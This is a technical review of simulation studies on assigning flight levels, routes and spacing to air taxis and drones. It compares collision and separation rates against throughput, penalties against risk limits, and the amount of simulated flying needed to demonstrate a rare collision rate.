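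The NMAC rates may also be too low. An aircraft moves 900 metres in one ten-second step, about six times the NMAC distance, so a simulator that checks distances only at the end of each step would miss some close passes. The distance for a loss of separation is also about six times the NMAC distance, so aircraft passing at random should have about six losses of separation for every NMAC. With random levels they had about 25, which suggests that the simulator missed some NMACs, though pairs that flew near each other in the same direction could also explain some of the gap. Missed passes would affect both ways of choosing a level, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the rates.

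### Fewer passengers and longer waits

When all the routes ahead are crowded, Vesel's program can hold an aircraft on the ground until the traffic has passed. The drawback of this appears in a separate New York test, which had only one level, so the program didn't have to choose one. The test compared the program with "first-dispatch", which assigns an aircraft to each passenger, never changes the assignment and lets aircraft leave immediately.

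| Measure | First-dispatch, 100 aircraft | Full program, 100 aircraft | First-dispatch, 200 aircraft | Full program, 200 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs per aircraft-hour | 1.06 | 0.51 | 1.91 | 1.10 |
| Losses of separation per aircraft-hour | 23.6 | 20.0 | 42.1 | 38.0 |
| Passengers per aircraft-hour | 10.5 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 7.8 |
| Average wait, seconds | 111 | 107 | 66 | 242 |
| Longest wait, seconds | 561 | 404 | 308 | 936 |
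| Flight time ÷ shortest possible | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.90 |

With 100 aircraft, throughput was 25% lower than under first-dispatch. The ten runs varied a lot (the standard deviation was 2.2 passengers per aircraft-hour), so the size of that loss is uncertain. With 200 aircraft, the loss was 23% and the runs varied little. With 100 aircraft, waits were no longer than under first-dispatch, and the longest wait was shorter. With 200, the average wait was almost four times as long.

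Vesel describes the effect of holding on throughput as slight, but losing a quarter of the passengers would matter a great deal to an operator. Carrying fewer passengers also makes the program's safety improvement smaller per passenger delivered than per aircraft-hour. With 100 aircraft, the program had 36% fewer NMACs per passenger delivered than first-dispatch, but 13% more losses of separation.

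In the test of level choice, the density-based program could also hold aircraft, so some of its advantage over random choice may have come from delaying flights rather than choosing better levels. As a rough estimate, scaling the random results back to one level gives about 0.78 NMACs and 19.2 losses of separation per aircraft-hour. The full program had 0.51 and 20.0 on one level, where it could hold aircraft but not choose a level. If the random program never held aircraft, holding alone may have cut NMACs by about a third and left losses of separation roughly unchanged.

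A cleaner experiment would let both programs hold aircraft, or neither, and would report throughput with several levels. Vesel reports it for only one level, so we can't tell whether adding levels would reverse the drop in passengers carried.

### What the air taxi rates leave out

The largest omission is in-flight avoidance, which Vesel's program includes but the simulator was too slow to run with 100 or more aircraft. In smaller tests, the program identified aircraft that would lose separation within 60 seconds and searched for a better path for each. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones. Each move was a left turn, a right turn or straight ahead.

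In-flight avoidance made far more difference than the choice of level. On a map of the San Francisco Bay Area with one level, 80 aircraft with in-flight avoidance had 0.003 NMACs per aircraft-hour. With 100 aircraft and no avoidance, the rate was 0.446, roughly 150 times as high with only 25% more aircraft. A good choice of level halved the rate. No test combined several levels with in-flight avoidance, so a good choice of level might not halve the rate when aircraft also avoid each other in flight. Avoidance might already prevent most of the NMACs that a better level would have prevented. Or thinner traffic on each level might make avoidance work better, because a turn away from one aircraft is less likely to lead towards another.

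The simulation also leaves out climbs and descents. Aircraft are on their assigned level as soon as they take off, so they never have the conflicts with climbing and descending traffic that dominated the Delft simulations. Keeping one level for the whole flight avoids extra climbs but prevents the program from correcting a choice that turns out badly. Its forecast covers only the first 200 seconds, while a trip of two-thirds of the map's width, which Vesel used to set the demand, takes about 300 seconds.

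The computer also has every aircraft's exact position and heading. The Gaussian hills allow for aircraft changing course, but the simulation has no wind, faulty position reports or lost messages.

These rates can't be compared directly with a target level of safety. They assume that no one and nothing takes avoiding action, and the share of these NMACs that would become collisions is unknown. An aircraft-hour in this study also includes time on the ground, unlike a flight hour. With four levels, the rate of 0.095 NMACs per aircraft-hour means that two of the 100 aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other somewhere over the city about every six minutes, which would be unacceptable in service.

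### Moving the flights that cause most conflicts

A program that assigns levels one departure at a time can leave earlier flights on levels that no longer suit the traffic. *Cluster & Disperse* (2025) considers all the flights that will cross a sector together and allows any of them to move. Given each flight's entry point, exit point and entry time, the program has to find it a level and a path so that no two flights on the same level come closer than the separation minimum.

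The software first finds the points where flights on the same level would conflict and groups nearby points into clusters. In each cluster, it moves the flights that cause the most trouble to other levels. This may create new conflicts, so it repeats the process until the levels are well balanced. A second routine then removes the remaining conflicts within each level by bending flight paths into gentle arcs.

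It makes sense to move the flights with the most conflicts first. Suppose one northbound flight crosses a stream of five eastbound flights and conflicts with all of them. Moving one eastbound flight removes one conflict, but moving the northbound flight removes all five.

The method is a heuristic, so it isn't guaranteed to find a solution for every pattern of traffic. It gives each flight one level for the whole sector, so the flight must climb or descend to that level before it enters, and someone else must keep it clear of traffic while it does. The method also treats each path as an exact function of time, so a flight that arrives two minutes late may meet aircraft that the plan had kept away from it.

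### Putting collision probability into each flight's cost

In *Reducing Collision Risk in Multi-Agent Path Planning*, Li, Mittal and colleagues (2022) built uncertainty into their planning method and tested it on the flight plans of 75 airliners that left the two main Paris airports on 3 July 2017. They turned each plan into a series of choices between neighbouring waypoints. At each choice, an aircraft could stay at its level or move up or down by 5,000 feet. It had a 95% chance of reaching the chosen waypoint and a 5% chance of ending up at a different neighbouring one.

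An aircraft pays a cost for straying from its original plan and for arriving late. It also pays for the risk of sharing a waypoint and level with someone else at the same time:

collision cost = k × [1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …]

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that each of the other aircraft will be there. If three others have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 64%. The constant k sets how heavily the risk of a meeting is weighted against departures from the plan. With k at 10, as in the French test, the risk in this example adds a penalty of 6.4, whereas being one waypoint away from the plan adds 1 at each step, so a short detour is worthwhile.

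Each aircraft's best plan depends on what the others do, so choosing the plans is a game in the mathematical sense. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no aircraft can do better by changing only its own plan. Li and colleagues proved that a central computer can find an equilibrium, without the aircraft negotiating, by minimising a single function for the whole fleet. In each round, the computer works out every aircraft's best response to the current plans and moves each plan part of the way towards that response. If it moved them all the way, two aircraft trying to avoid each other might both move to the same new place.

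*Congestion-aware path coordination game with Markov decision process dynamics* (Li, Calderone and Açıkmeşe, 2022) tested an earlier version of the game on simulated warehouse robots, using a rough measure of congestion. The French version uses the actual probability of a meeting instead, which makes the function harder to minimise. The computer may settle on an equilibrium even when a different set of plans would have a lower total cost.

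In the French test, the highest risk for any aircraft at any time fell from 94% to about 3% within ten rounds. The model counted a "collision" whenever two aircraft used the same waypoint and the same 5,000-foot step within the same short interval, so the 94% was not the chance of a crash. Real airliners can safely pass over the same waypoint 1,000 feet apart, so some of the flights counted as colliding may have been properly separated. The model also left out the controllers who would have kept the real flights apart.

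The test provides little evidence about the value of changing levels in particular. Li and colleagues set the penalty for being one level away from the plan at least ten times as high as the penalty for being one waypoint away, so the computer probably removed most of the risk by changing routes. How much delay the improvement adds is unknown, because they left that question for later work.

### Choosing the level together with the route and departure time

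In more recent studies of air taxis and drones, the software chooses each flight's level as part of a larger plan, because the most efficient way to separate two flights depends on the rest of the fleet.

*Noise-Aware Fleet Scheduling for On-Demand Urban Air Mobility with Alternative Flight Paths* (Chen, Kronqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chose a height, route and departure time for every flight in a simulation of Stockholm, including empty flights to the next passenger. Aircraft cruised at 300 or 500 metres, and no two at the same height could come within 180 metres of each other. The program minimised a weighted sum of flight costs, delays and noise over populated areas, but could not break the separation rule to lower that sum.

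The largest experiment had 30 aircraft, ten vertiports and 100 requests. The program had to serve every request, so the separation rule could cause delays and detours but could not reduce the number of passengers. With one route between each pair of vertiports, departures were late by a total of 31 time steps. With eight routes, that fell to 23, or less than a quarter of a step per request. With the separation rule off, the program produced 16 pairs of flights that broke it in one small area within ten time steps, compared with none when the rule was on. This is a better trade-off than holding aircraft under Vesel's program, but the problem was also easier, because Chen and colleagues assumed that every request was known in advance and that every flight kept exactly to its schedule. Like Vesel, they did not check separation during take-off and landing.

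Such plans take a lot of computing because each request can have hundreds of combinations of route, height and departure time. A list of all conflicting pairs was too big for the computer's memory, so the program checks only candidate plans for conflicts and adds a constraint when it finds one. With an hour on a laptop, it found a valid plan in all 40 test cases. It proved the plan was the best possible in 19 of the 20 cases with 60 requests, but in only one of the 20 with 100. An hour is acceptable for a schedule made the day before, but much too slow for a program that has to decide every ten seconds.

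#### Plans that tolerate delays

A plan that depends on exact timing can fail when a flight leaves late. In *Resilient conflict detection and resolution for high-uncertainty constrained urban airspace operations*, Badea, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2025) compared such a plan with a looser one for delivery-sized drones over the streets of Vienna. Operators asked for 120 flights a minute, and the airspace had ten flight levels, 50 feet apart.

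The looser plan limits how many drones may cross each street intersection at each level, to one every 5, 10 or 20 seconds, rather than keeping particular pairs of drones apart. Before departure, a program gives each drone one of up to five routes and one of the ten levels, keeping the total flight time as short as possible. Higher levels and longer routes take more time, so the program assigns them mainly when an intersection is full. Most drones got the lowest level, and at least 80% got the shortest route. With longer intervals between crossings, more drones got higher levels and longer routes. If drones still met at an intersection, in-flight rules made one of them slow down or, unlike an airliner, stop in midair.

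The exact plan instead gave each drone a time of arrival at every waypoint. When every drone left on time and there was no wind, it was about as safe as the looser plan with 20-second intervals. It also worked well in wind, because the drones adjusted their speed to stay on time. But when 30% of drones left late, by an average of 10 or 30 seconds, losses of separation rose substantially under the exact plan and stayed roughly constant under the looser one. The late drones flew faster to catch up, which brought them into conflict with others.

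The same weakness could affect any program that picks a level because a forecast shows a gap in traffic there. Vesel's widening Gaussians help by giving distant gaps less weight. Badea and colleagues get a similar effect by keeping intersections uncrowded, so a drone that arrives at the wrong time usually meets only one other drone.

### Changing level during the flight

Another way to deal with bad forecasts is to let aircraft change level during the flight. Murthy, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM*, trained simulated air taxis to do this over South Austin, Texas. The 136 aircraft flew along fixed corridors at five heights between 1,000 and 3,000 feet. Each aircraft could detect others within 2.5 km and decided for itself whether to climb, descend or stay level, without a central computer.

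The aircraft learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly tries actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. An aircraft lost reward when others were near it at the same height, and lost more the closer they were. It could also gain reward for being quiet, which favours flying high, and lose reward for climbing, because each extra 500 feet added about 5% to the trip's energy use.

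These aims can conflict when software chooses a level. With a small weight on noise, aircraft flew high but came down when they needed to avoid others. Once noise made up about a fifth of the reward, they crowded at 3,000 feet and stayed there even when other aircraft were close, and losses of separation rose. When energy mattered more, most stayed at 1,000 feet and climbed only to avoid others. An operator who adjusted the weights to reduce noise or save battery could therefore make flights less safe without changing any separation rule.

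Murthy and colleagues also compared a learned policy with a simple rule. Under the rule, each stream of traffic approaching an intersection gets a level in turn, and aircraft without one wait in the air until their turn comes. The results are averages over 20 traffic scenarios:

| Measure | Simple rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation per scenario | 0 | 4.30 |
| Travel time, seconds | 635 | 585 |
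| Time stopped in the air, seconds | 93 | 0 |
| Climbs to a higher level | 1.5 | 10.6 |

The learned policy saved 50 seconds a trip but caused about one loss of separation for every 32 flights. These losses were serious because the separation minimum was 150 metres, about the distance that Vesel counts as an NMAC. Policies trained on separation alone did better but still averaged between 0.7 and 1.8 losses per scenario.

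The learned policy also made aircraft climb about once every 55 seconds. With only five levels, they must have descended nearly as often. Passengers would probably dislike this, and the policy in the comparison had no penalty for energy use. Unlike Vesel's, this simulation included the climbs and descents.

The simple rule achieved its perfect record by making aircraft wait, and hovering takes more power than anything else an air taxi does. Murthy and colleagues estimate that a typical design needs about 362 kilowatts to hover. At that power, 93 seconds of hovering would use about 34 megajoules, 1.5 times as much as a vertical take-off and landing combined. Holding the aircraft on the ground would save most of that energy, but only if the program could predict the queue before take-off.

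## How much throughput does a safety margin cost?

Most of the programs that choose flight levels gave up some passengers, time or energy for safety, and their designers had to tell the software how much to give up. A designer can set a price for each violation, such as a collision or a loss of separation, and have the software subtract it from the traffic served:

maximise: flights − k × violations

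Here k is the number of flights that the designer would give up to prevent one violation. Or the designer can fix the acceptable risk and let the software serve as much traffic as it can within it:

maximise: flights, provided that risk ≤ limit

### A penalty or a limit

Suppose software for an air taxi network can choose one of three spacings or ground every flight. The numbers are invented. The last three columns show the score under penalties of different sizes.

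| Spacing | Flights per hour | Collisions per hour | k = 1,000 | k = 100,000 | k = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide | 40 | 10⁻⁷ | 40.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| Medium | 60 | 10⁻⁵ | 60.0 | 59.0 | −40 |
| Tight | 80 | 10⁻³ | 79.0 | −20 | −9,920 |

When the penalty k is 1,000 flights per collision, the software chooses tight spacing and has a collision about every six weeks of continuous operation. Tight spacing adds 20 flights an hour to the score, and the penalty subtracts only one. When k is 100,000, the software chooses medium spacing and has a collision about every 11 years. Raising k makes collisions rarer, but under any finite penalty, enough extra flights will outweigh a collision.

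A limit of 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour rules out medium and tight spacing, no matter how many passengers are waiting. If the limit is 10⁻⁸, even wide spacing fails, so the software grounds every aircraft. Whoever sets a limit therefore has to check that some useful service can meet it.

A penalty and a limit can lead to the same choice, but they respond differently to demand. With k at 30,000, the software in the example chooses medium spacing. If demand grew so that tight spacing could carry 100 flights an hour instead of 80, the software would switch to tight spacing, and the collision risk would rise a hundredfold. A limit would keep the software at medium spacing, and the additional passengers would have to wait.

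Human air traffic control uses limits, such as the caps EUROCONTROL describes on the number of flights in a busy sector. Penalties are common in software trained by reinforcement learning, which needs a single score. For example, the drones in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) learn when to change speed, and the penalty for coming too close to another drone is the main term in their reward.

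When a system is tuned for its average score, a finite penalty for near mid-air collisions (NMACs) can still let it trade safety for throughput. In *Predictive Sectorization and Bayesian Optimized Consensus for Admission Control* (April 2026), Dhodapkar, Smidt and colleagues tuned a system that decides which aircraft may enter a sector. Each 30-minute simulation earned points for admitting aircraft and lost points for making them hold, change speed or ask again. Any NMAC set the score to −100, regardless of the other terms. The best settings for Chicago O'Hare scored 127, so no single run with an NMAC could match them. But settings that score 127 and have an NMAC in one run out of 20 would average about 116, which beats settings that always score 110 without an NMAC. Dhodapkar and colleagues say that they set the weights for the other terms by intuition.

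### The Pareto frontier

A setting is on the Pareto frontier if no other available setting carries more traffic without adding risk, or lowers risk without losing traffic. All four settings in the example are on the frontier. A fifth setting with 50 flights an hour and 10⁻⁴ collisions would not be on it, because medium spacing carries more flights and has fewer collisions.

There is no good reason to use a setting that is off the frontier. Simulations can inform the choice between settings on the frontier, but people still have to judge how much risk the extra traffic is worth.

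### Merging two corridors

*ETA Coordination at UAM Corridor Merging Points* (Pruekprasert, Nakadai and Nishinari, August 2026) measures the trade-off for air taxis at a merge. It simulates two corridors that join to form a third, each 1,500 metres long. Vehicles enter the first two alternately for ten minutes, and each vehicle's preferred time is the earliest possible. A scheduler gives each vehicle an arrival time at the merge, first come, first served. The intended gap between vehicles is just long enough to keep them 200 metres apart, plus a margin of 8 metres.

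The time gap vehicles need depends on how their speeds vary between waypoints. In the shared corridor, they may fly at 50 to 70 metres a second and have 25 seconds to get through. Halfway through that time, a vehicle that starts at the lowest speed and speeds up later has covered 625 metres, while one that starts at the highest speed and then slows down has covered 875, even though both arrive on time. The worst-case bound sets a gap large enough to keep two vehicles far enough apart even if the one in front starts slowly and the one behind starts fast.

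The statistical bound instead treats acceleration as random and gives a range of positions that should contain the vehicle throughout a corridor with at least 90% probability. Because the range has to hold at every tenth of a second, it extends about 3.5 standard deviations to either side of the expected position. Pruekprasert and colleagues tried standard deviations of 6 and 3 metres per second squared for acceleration, and the smaller one gives shorter gaps. A 10% chance of leaving the range is far higher than a target level of safety, so the vehicles would still need their own collision avoidance.

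The simulation then disturbed the traffic. At level 4, for example, every vehicle in two stretches of the route had to brake hard for four seconds in every ten. This could slow vehicles below the minimum speed, and the schedules did not allow for that. Each table cell gives the number of runs, out of 30, that had a collision and the average number of vehicles that got through safely.

| Disturbance level | Worst-case bound | Statistical bound, 6 m/s² | Statistical bound, 3 m/s² | No schedule |
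|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0; 79.0 | 0; 87.0 | 0; 107.0 | 30; 7.3 |
| 1 | 0; 79.0 | 0; 87.0 | 0; 107.0 | 30; 6.8 |
| 2 | 0; 78.7 | 0; 87.0 | 0; 107.0 | 30; 5.9 |
| 3 | 0; 78.5 | 1; 86.7 | 8; 98.6 | 30; 5.7 |
| 4 | 0; 78.1 | 20; 61.0 | 29; 29.0 | 30; 6.1 |
| 5 | 10; 76.5 | 28; 50.7 | 30; 15.8 | 30; 5.0 |

Pruekprasert and colleagues report a "collision rate" in per cent without defining it. Every value is a multiple of one-thirtieth, so it must be the share of runs that had a collision, not a rate per flight or per hour. They also do not state how close two vehicles must come to count as colliding.

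In calm conditions, the worst-case bound carried 26% fewer vehicles than the loosest bound, and neither had any collisions. At level 4, the worst-case bound still had none, while the statistical bounds had collisions in 67% and 97% of runs. Those collisions came from the forced braking, which affected every vehicle in a stretch at once. Ordinary randomness doesn't explain them, because fixed limits on acceleration and braking kept the standard deviation of the simulated vehicles' random acceleration to about 2 metres per second squared, less than either statistical bound assumed.

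Fewer vehicles also got through at level 4 under the looser bounds, but the count probably reflects how long each run lasted before its first collision, so wide gaps may still reduce throughput in rough conditions. Without a schedule, every run had a collision and only five to seven vehicles got through in ten minutes, which suggests that a collision ended the run or blocked the corridor.

These results show how too small a penalty for collisions could lead software to accept them. Suppose that conditions are calm 90% of the time and at level 4 the rest of the time. On average, the loosest bound would let through about 20 more vehicles per run than the worst-case bound, but there would be a collision in about one run in ten. Software that counts each collision as a loss of less than about 210 vehicles would choose the loosest bound.

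No collisions occurred with the worst-case bound at level 4, which is encouraging, but the test was short. Each run covers about one flight hour, and 30 hours without a collision are compatible with a true rate of one collision every ten hours.

### Keeping aircraft out of a sector

A controller can also protect a crowded area by admitting fewer aircraft. In the system that Dhodapkar and colleagues tuned, the aircraft themselves decide whether to admit another. An aircraft about to enter a sector requests the flight plans of those inside and works out a plan that avoids them all, which a majority must then accept. If it can't find such a plan, it tries a different speed and then a holding pattern. If those fail, it is not allowed to enter.

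The voting follows Paxos, a method that lets computers agree even when some messages get lost. Any two majorities share at least one member, so each new vote includes at least one aircraft that has a record of the last plan the group accepted. This prevents the group from accepting two conflicting plans for the same sector.

More than 96% of entries succeeded in synthetic traffic with up to 160 aircraft. That figure includes aircraft that had to hold first, so it is a poor measure of delay. Holding was the most common way to resolve conflicts in the tests with real traffic, because changing speed often didn't work.

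NMACs still occurred, and the safest grid depended on the traffic. With recorded flights around New York's Kennedy airport, a two-by-two grid of sectors had the fewest NMACs, with no more than one at any traffic level. Finer grids divided the converging streams of arrivals between sectors, and aircraft on either side of a boundary came too close. With synthetic traffic, the two-by-two grid was the worst, with 40 NMACs at 160 aircraft, compared with eight for a 16-by-16 grid. Dhodapkar and colleagues attribute this to the two-by-two grid having few boundaries, since aircraft negotiate when they cross one.

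The reversal is less certain than these figures suggest. The same paper later reports that the two-by-two grid had the highest NMAC rate at Kennedy, and it recommends four by four, which had no NMACs with 60 aircraft. The tests also covered different ranges, and those at Kennedy went up to 80 aircraft and six-by-six grids. If the reversal is real, a designer who relies on a frontier measured with random traffic could choose a dangerous grid for an airport.

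Finer grids also need more negotiation. With 60 aircraft, coordination between sectors took 32 seconds of computing time on the two-by-two grid and 67 seconds on the six-by-six grid. In one run with 80 aircraft, several aircraft in the same sector kept interrupting one another's proposals. That run took 1,752 seconds, while most took less than 200. Messages were perfectly reliable in all these runs.

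### Refusing flights before take-off

Altiscope, an Airbus project on drone traffic, measured the effect on throughput of refusing flights. In *Effectiveness of Preflight Deconfliction in High-Density UAS Operations*, Sachs, Dienes and colleagues (2018) simulated drones about the size of an air taxi in a square 10 nautical miles on each side. All flew at the same altitude, with a separation minimum of 500 feet. One program rerouted each flight around the others just before departure. Another, the filing service, changed no plans and refused any flight whose plan conflicted with an approved one.

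Sachs and colleagues ran 64 combinations of traffic, demand pattern and method for 120 simulated hours each. The table gives their results for a demand pattern modelled on the Chinese city of Shenzhen, with 1,000 flights requested per hour. A collision means that two drones came within 10 metres of each other.

| Method | Losses of separation per flight hour | Collisions per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
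| None | 14.0 | 0.106 |
| Rerouting | 5.3 | 0.044 |
| Filing service | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| Both | 1.8 | 0.015 |

Both methods together cut losses of separation by 87% in this case, but much of the reduction came from having fewer drones in the air. Without deconfliction, losses per flight hour rose in proportion to traffic, so cancelling half the flights at random would halve the rate. After adjusting for traffic across all the patterns, Sachs and colleagues found that rerouting alone cut losses by about 16%, and both methods together by about 61%.

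The system had to block more than half of the flights to achieve those reductions, and it was still far from safe, since a rate of 0.015 means one collision every 67 flight hours. The filing service should have refused every conflicting plan, so either it missed some conflicts or the drones strayed from their plans. Sachs and colleagues concluded that simple preflight rules could not make such dense traffic safe and planned to test height changes, speed control, one-way corridors and rerouting in flight.

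### When one manoeuvre causes the next conflict

Risk rose smoothly with traffic in the Altiscope runs without deconfliction, because no drone reacted to any other. When aircraft do react, it can jump. Suppose that each avoiding manoeuvre causes r new conflicts on average, and that each of those leads to another manoeuvre. One original conflict then grows into:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r) conflicts

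The total is 2 if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.9 and 100 if r is 0.99. If r reaches 1, the chain may never end. Crowding increases r, so an airspace can seem to have plenty of room and then fail after a modest increase in traffic.

*Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2017) treats these chain reactions as a problem of stability. *CAMDA* (Sunil, 2018) uses simulations of lighter traffic to estimate the density at which the reactions spread uncontrollably. Tra also estimated this density for layered airspace.

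*Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019) simulates drones crossing a square with 10 km sides at a single altitude. An older avoidance system evaluates each possible turn against every nearby aircraft separately and picks the turn whose worst outcome is least bad. A newer version adds a correction that a neural network learned in simulated traffic. The network's reward penalised near mid-air collisions (NMACs, defined here as passes within 150 metres), other close passes, sharp turns, unnecessary alerts and flying away from the destination.

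| Take-offs per km² per hour | NMACs, no avoidance | NMACs, older system | Route length, older system | NMACs, learned correction | Route length, learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 1.11 | 3.0 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 30.2 | 5.4 | 1.21 | 4.9 | 1.21 |
| 40 | 57.6 | 8.2 | 3.09 | 5.1 | 1.44 |
| 60 | 85.5 | 92.3 | 7.69 | 17.4 | 1.62 |

NMACs are given per 1,000 flight hours, and a route length of 1 is a straight line to the destination. When traffic demand rose by half, from 40 to 60 take-offs, the NMAC rate under the older system rose elevenfold. Routes more than doubled in length as aircraft dodged one another. At a constant speed, the extra take-offs and longer routes together would put almost four times as many aircraft in the air at once, each with more neighbours to dodge. At 60 take-offs, aircraft using the system had more NMACs per flight hour than aircraft with no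 avoidance at all, and about eight times as many per trip because each trip took much longer.

Li and colleagues also plotted Pareto frontiers between NMACs and route length, and the learned versions had the best combinations of the two. With the correction, aircraft ignored some distant traffic that the older system would have turned away from, but still turned sharply when another aircraft came close. NMACs still more than tripled between 40 and 60 take-offs, so the learned system may only have moved the jump to a higher density.

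#### Traffic that stays orderly

*Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes* (Hand, Mao and Feron, 2010) studies two endless streams of aircraft that cross at the same altitude. Each aircraft shifts sideways once as it enters the area, just far enough to clear the aircraft already there, and then flies straight. Those already inside never have to shift again, so no chain of conflicts can start.

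The shifts also stay small. For two narrow streams that cross at an angle θ with a separation minimum d, no aircraft has to move farther than:

largest shift = d ÷ sin(θ/2)

With a 5-mile minimum separation and streams crossing at a right angle, each aircraft has to shift by at most about 7 miles. Aircraft often need to shift less because they can follow a gap that an earlier one opened. Wider streams need larger shifts, but these still have a fixed limit.

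The proof covers only two streams at constant speed, and simulations with more than two suggest that simple avoidance rules may not keep the traffic stable. *Conflict Resolution and Traffic Complexity of Multiple Intersecting Flows of Aircraft* finds that, in a symmetrical crossing, the radius of airspace needed to resolve the conflicts grows with the fourth power of the number of streams. Doubling the number of streams would multiply the radius by about 16.

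In *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021), aircraft that avoided each other without coordinating sometimes returned to their starting arrangement and would have repeated the same manoeuvres forever. This never happened when they coordinated or when a planner resolved the whole scenario in advance. *Empirical exploration of air traffic and human dynamics in terminal airspaces* (2017) found that when a sector run by human controllers became congested, the flow of aircraft out of it fell, as the controllers turned more aircraft, put others in holding patterns and prioritised safety over efficiency.

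### Moving along the frontier or shifting it

Increasing every gap between aircraft by 10% lowers both risk and throughput, moving the system along the frontier between them. Better equipment or methods can shift the frontier, allowing more traffic at the same risk. For airliners, more accurate altimeters made the reduced vertical separation minimum possible, which added six flight levels within a fixed risk limit.

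#### Navigation

*Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) shows how navigation errors affect spacing. Its planner adds an allowance e to the horizontal minimum R and keeps the measured distance between two aircraft above R + e. They can then lose separation only if the measurement is wrong by more than e:

probability of a loss of separation ≤ probability that the error exceeds e

Suppose that R is 150 metres and that the error in relative position has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 metres in each horizontal direction. Keeping the probability to one in a million requires an e of about 105 metres, for a total spacing of 255 metres. If better navigation cuts the standard deviation to 5 metres, e falls to 26 metres and the spacing to 176. A single track could then carry about 45% more aircraft at the same speed with the same limit on risk. As with altimeters, the least reliable part of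 this estimate is the assumed tail of the error distribution.

#### Prediction

Pruekprasert and colleagues suggest switching between their two bounds according to how far vehicles stray from their schedules. With a perfect forecast, the scheduler could send 107 vehicles through in calm conditions and cut that to 78 before a level 4 disturbance, with no collisions in either case. Reacting to measured deviations would be less effective, because vehicles already in the corridor would be too close together when the braking began.

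In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) used a simple kind of prediction to double the highest throughput in their simulation, from 0.96 to 1.96 arrivals a second, with no increase in collision risk. In the simulation, 100 drones crossed a square, and each got a new destination on the edge whenever it arrived. Their earlier algorithm treated neighbouring drones as stationary obstacles and recalculated several times a second. The new one takes the neighbours' speed and direction into account, so drones need less room to avoid each other.

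That peak came in a square with sides of 275 metres. The drones could fly at 8 metres a second but averaged only about 5 towards their destinations, because they kept avoiding one another. In larger squares they flew faster and collided less, but their trips were longer and fewer arrived per second. Increasing the distance at which drones avoid each other would also be a move along the frontier, reducing both collisions and throughput.

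Balázs and colleagues measure collision risk as the share of all pairs of drones that are too close at any moment. When they increased the number of drones from 100 to 5,000 at the same density, this share fell, but the number of collisions rose about 270-fold. Each drone was therefore about five times as likely to be in a collision, an increase that a limit on the share of pairs would not have detected. The team also flew 100 real drones in a circle with a radius of 125 metres.

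#### Coordination

It can be hard to tell whether coordination has improved the trade-off between safety and throughput or only exchanged one for the other. *Metropolis II* simulated up to about 8,300 drones over Vienna under three systems. One resolved conflicts before take-off, another left them to the drones in flight, and a hybrid did both. Drones that relied on avoidance in flight had up to about ten times as many conflicts as those with pre-flight plans, but a similar number of losses of separation.

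The hybrid had the fewest losses of separation, but also the longest flights and delays. It sent many drones around the city centre on a ring road, which roughly halved the centre's peak density. At equal density in the centre, the hybrid's safety advantage shrank but did not disappear, so some of it came from keeping drones out of the busiest area and some from resolving conflicts better. Vesel's program halved NMACs on one level but carried a quarter fewer passengers, so lighter traffic may explain part of its improvement too.

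*Traffic conflict reduction based on distributed stochastic task allocation* (Öreg, Shin and Tsourdos, 2022) proposes lowering speeds as density rises, to give aircraft more time to react. Slower aircraft complete fewer trips per hour, so this reduces throughput unless it also prevents a chain of conflicts.

More space in the right place can even speed up traffic. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) simulated air taxis on eight routes merging into one corridor to San Francisco. When an aircraft has several close neighbours, avoiding one can bring it too close to another. Aircraft that learned to leave more room in advance had this problem less often and merged more efficiently than aircraft using the other methods tested.

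### When delay adds risk

Some of the traffic that a safety margin displaces creates risk elsewhere. An aircraft in a holding pattern still uses fuel or battery charge and can still collide with other aircraft. A passenger who gives up on a delayed short flight may drive instead, and driving is much more dangerous per mile than flying with an airline.

Restrictions can also push traffic into other crowded areas. European flow managers often protect a sector by capping how many flights may enter it each hour. *Regulation Zero 2* (2026) describes how managers in Munich, Vienna and Zurich might each set caps during the same thunderstorms without coordinating. One manager's cap could then divert flights into a sector that another manager is trying to protect.

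These effects are a good reason to measure total risk but a weaker reason to accept smaller margins, because much of the added risk depends on where the delay happens. An aircraft waiting at the gate cannot collide with anyone in the air, and flow managers can plan caps together. If a wider margin does increase accidents once diversions and longer flights are included, it is off the frontier, and a limit on total risk would also count against it.

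Such a limit should be set per trip rather than per flight hour, because an hourly rate can make a system with longer routes look safer than it is. At 40 take-offs in the simulation by Li and colleagues, the older system had half as many NMACs per flight hour as a simpler one that avoided only the nearest aircraft. But its routes were about two and a half times as long, so it probably had slightly more NMACs per trip.

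Waiting on the ground can do harm, however, since a patient could die if a drone carrying urgent medical supplies is refused takeoff. *Metropolis II* gave emergency flights the highest priority, which keeps the limit on risk in place and shifts more of the delay to flights carrying parcels and food.

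## How can simulation show that a rare collision is rare enough?

A simulation can cover far more flying than a trial with real aircraft, but a target level of safety still demands an enormous number of hours. If collisions happen independently at a rate of r per flight hour, the probability of having none in T hours is:

P(no collision) = exp(−r × T)

To show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below a limit of r per hour, a tester needs about 3 ÷ r hours without a collision, because a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing that many. For a limit of 5×10⁻⁹ per hour, that is 600 million hours with no collision, or about 950 million with one. ICAO's target counts fatal accidents, and a collision between two airliners counts as two, so on a strict reading both figures double.

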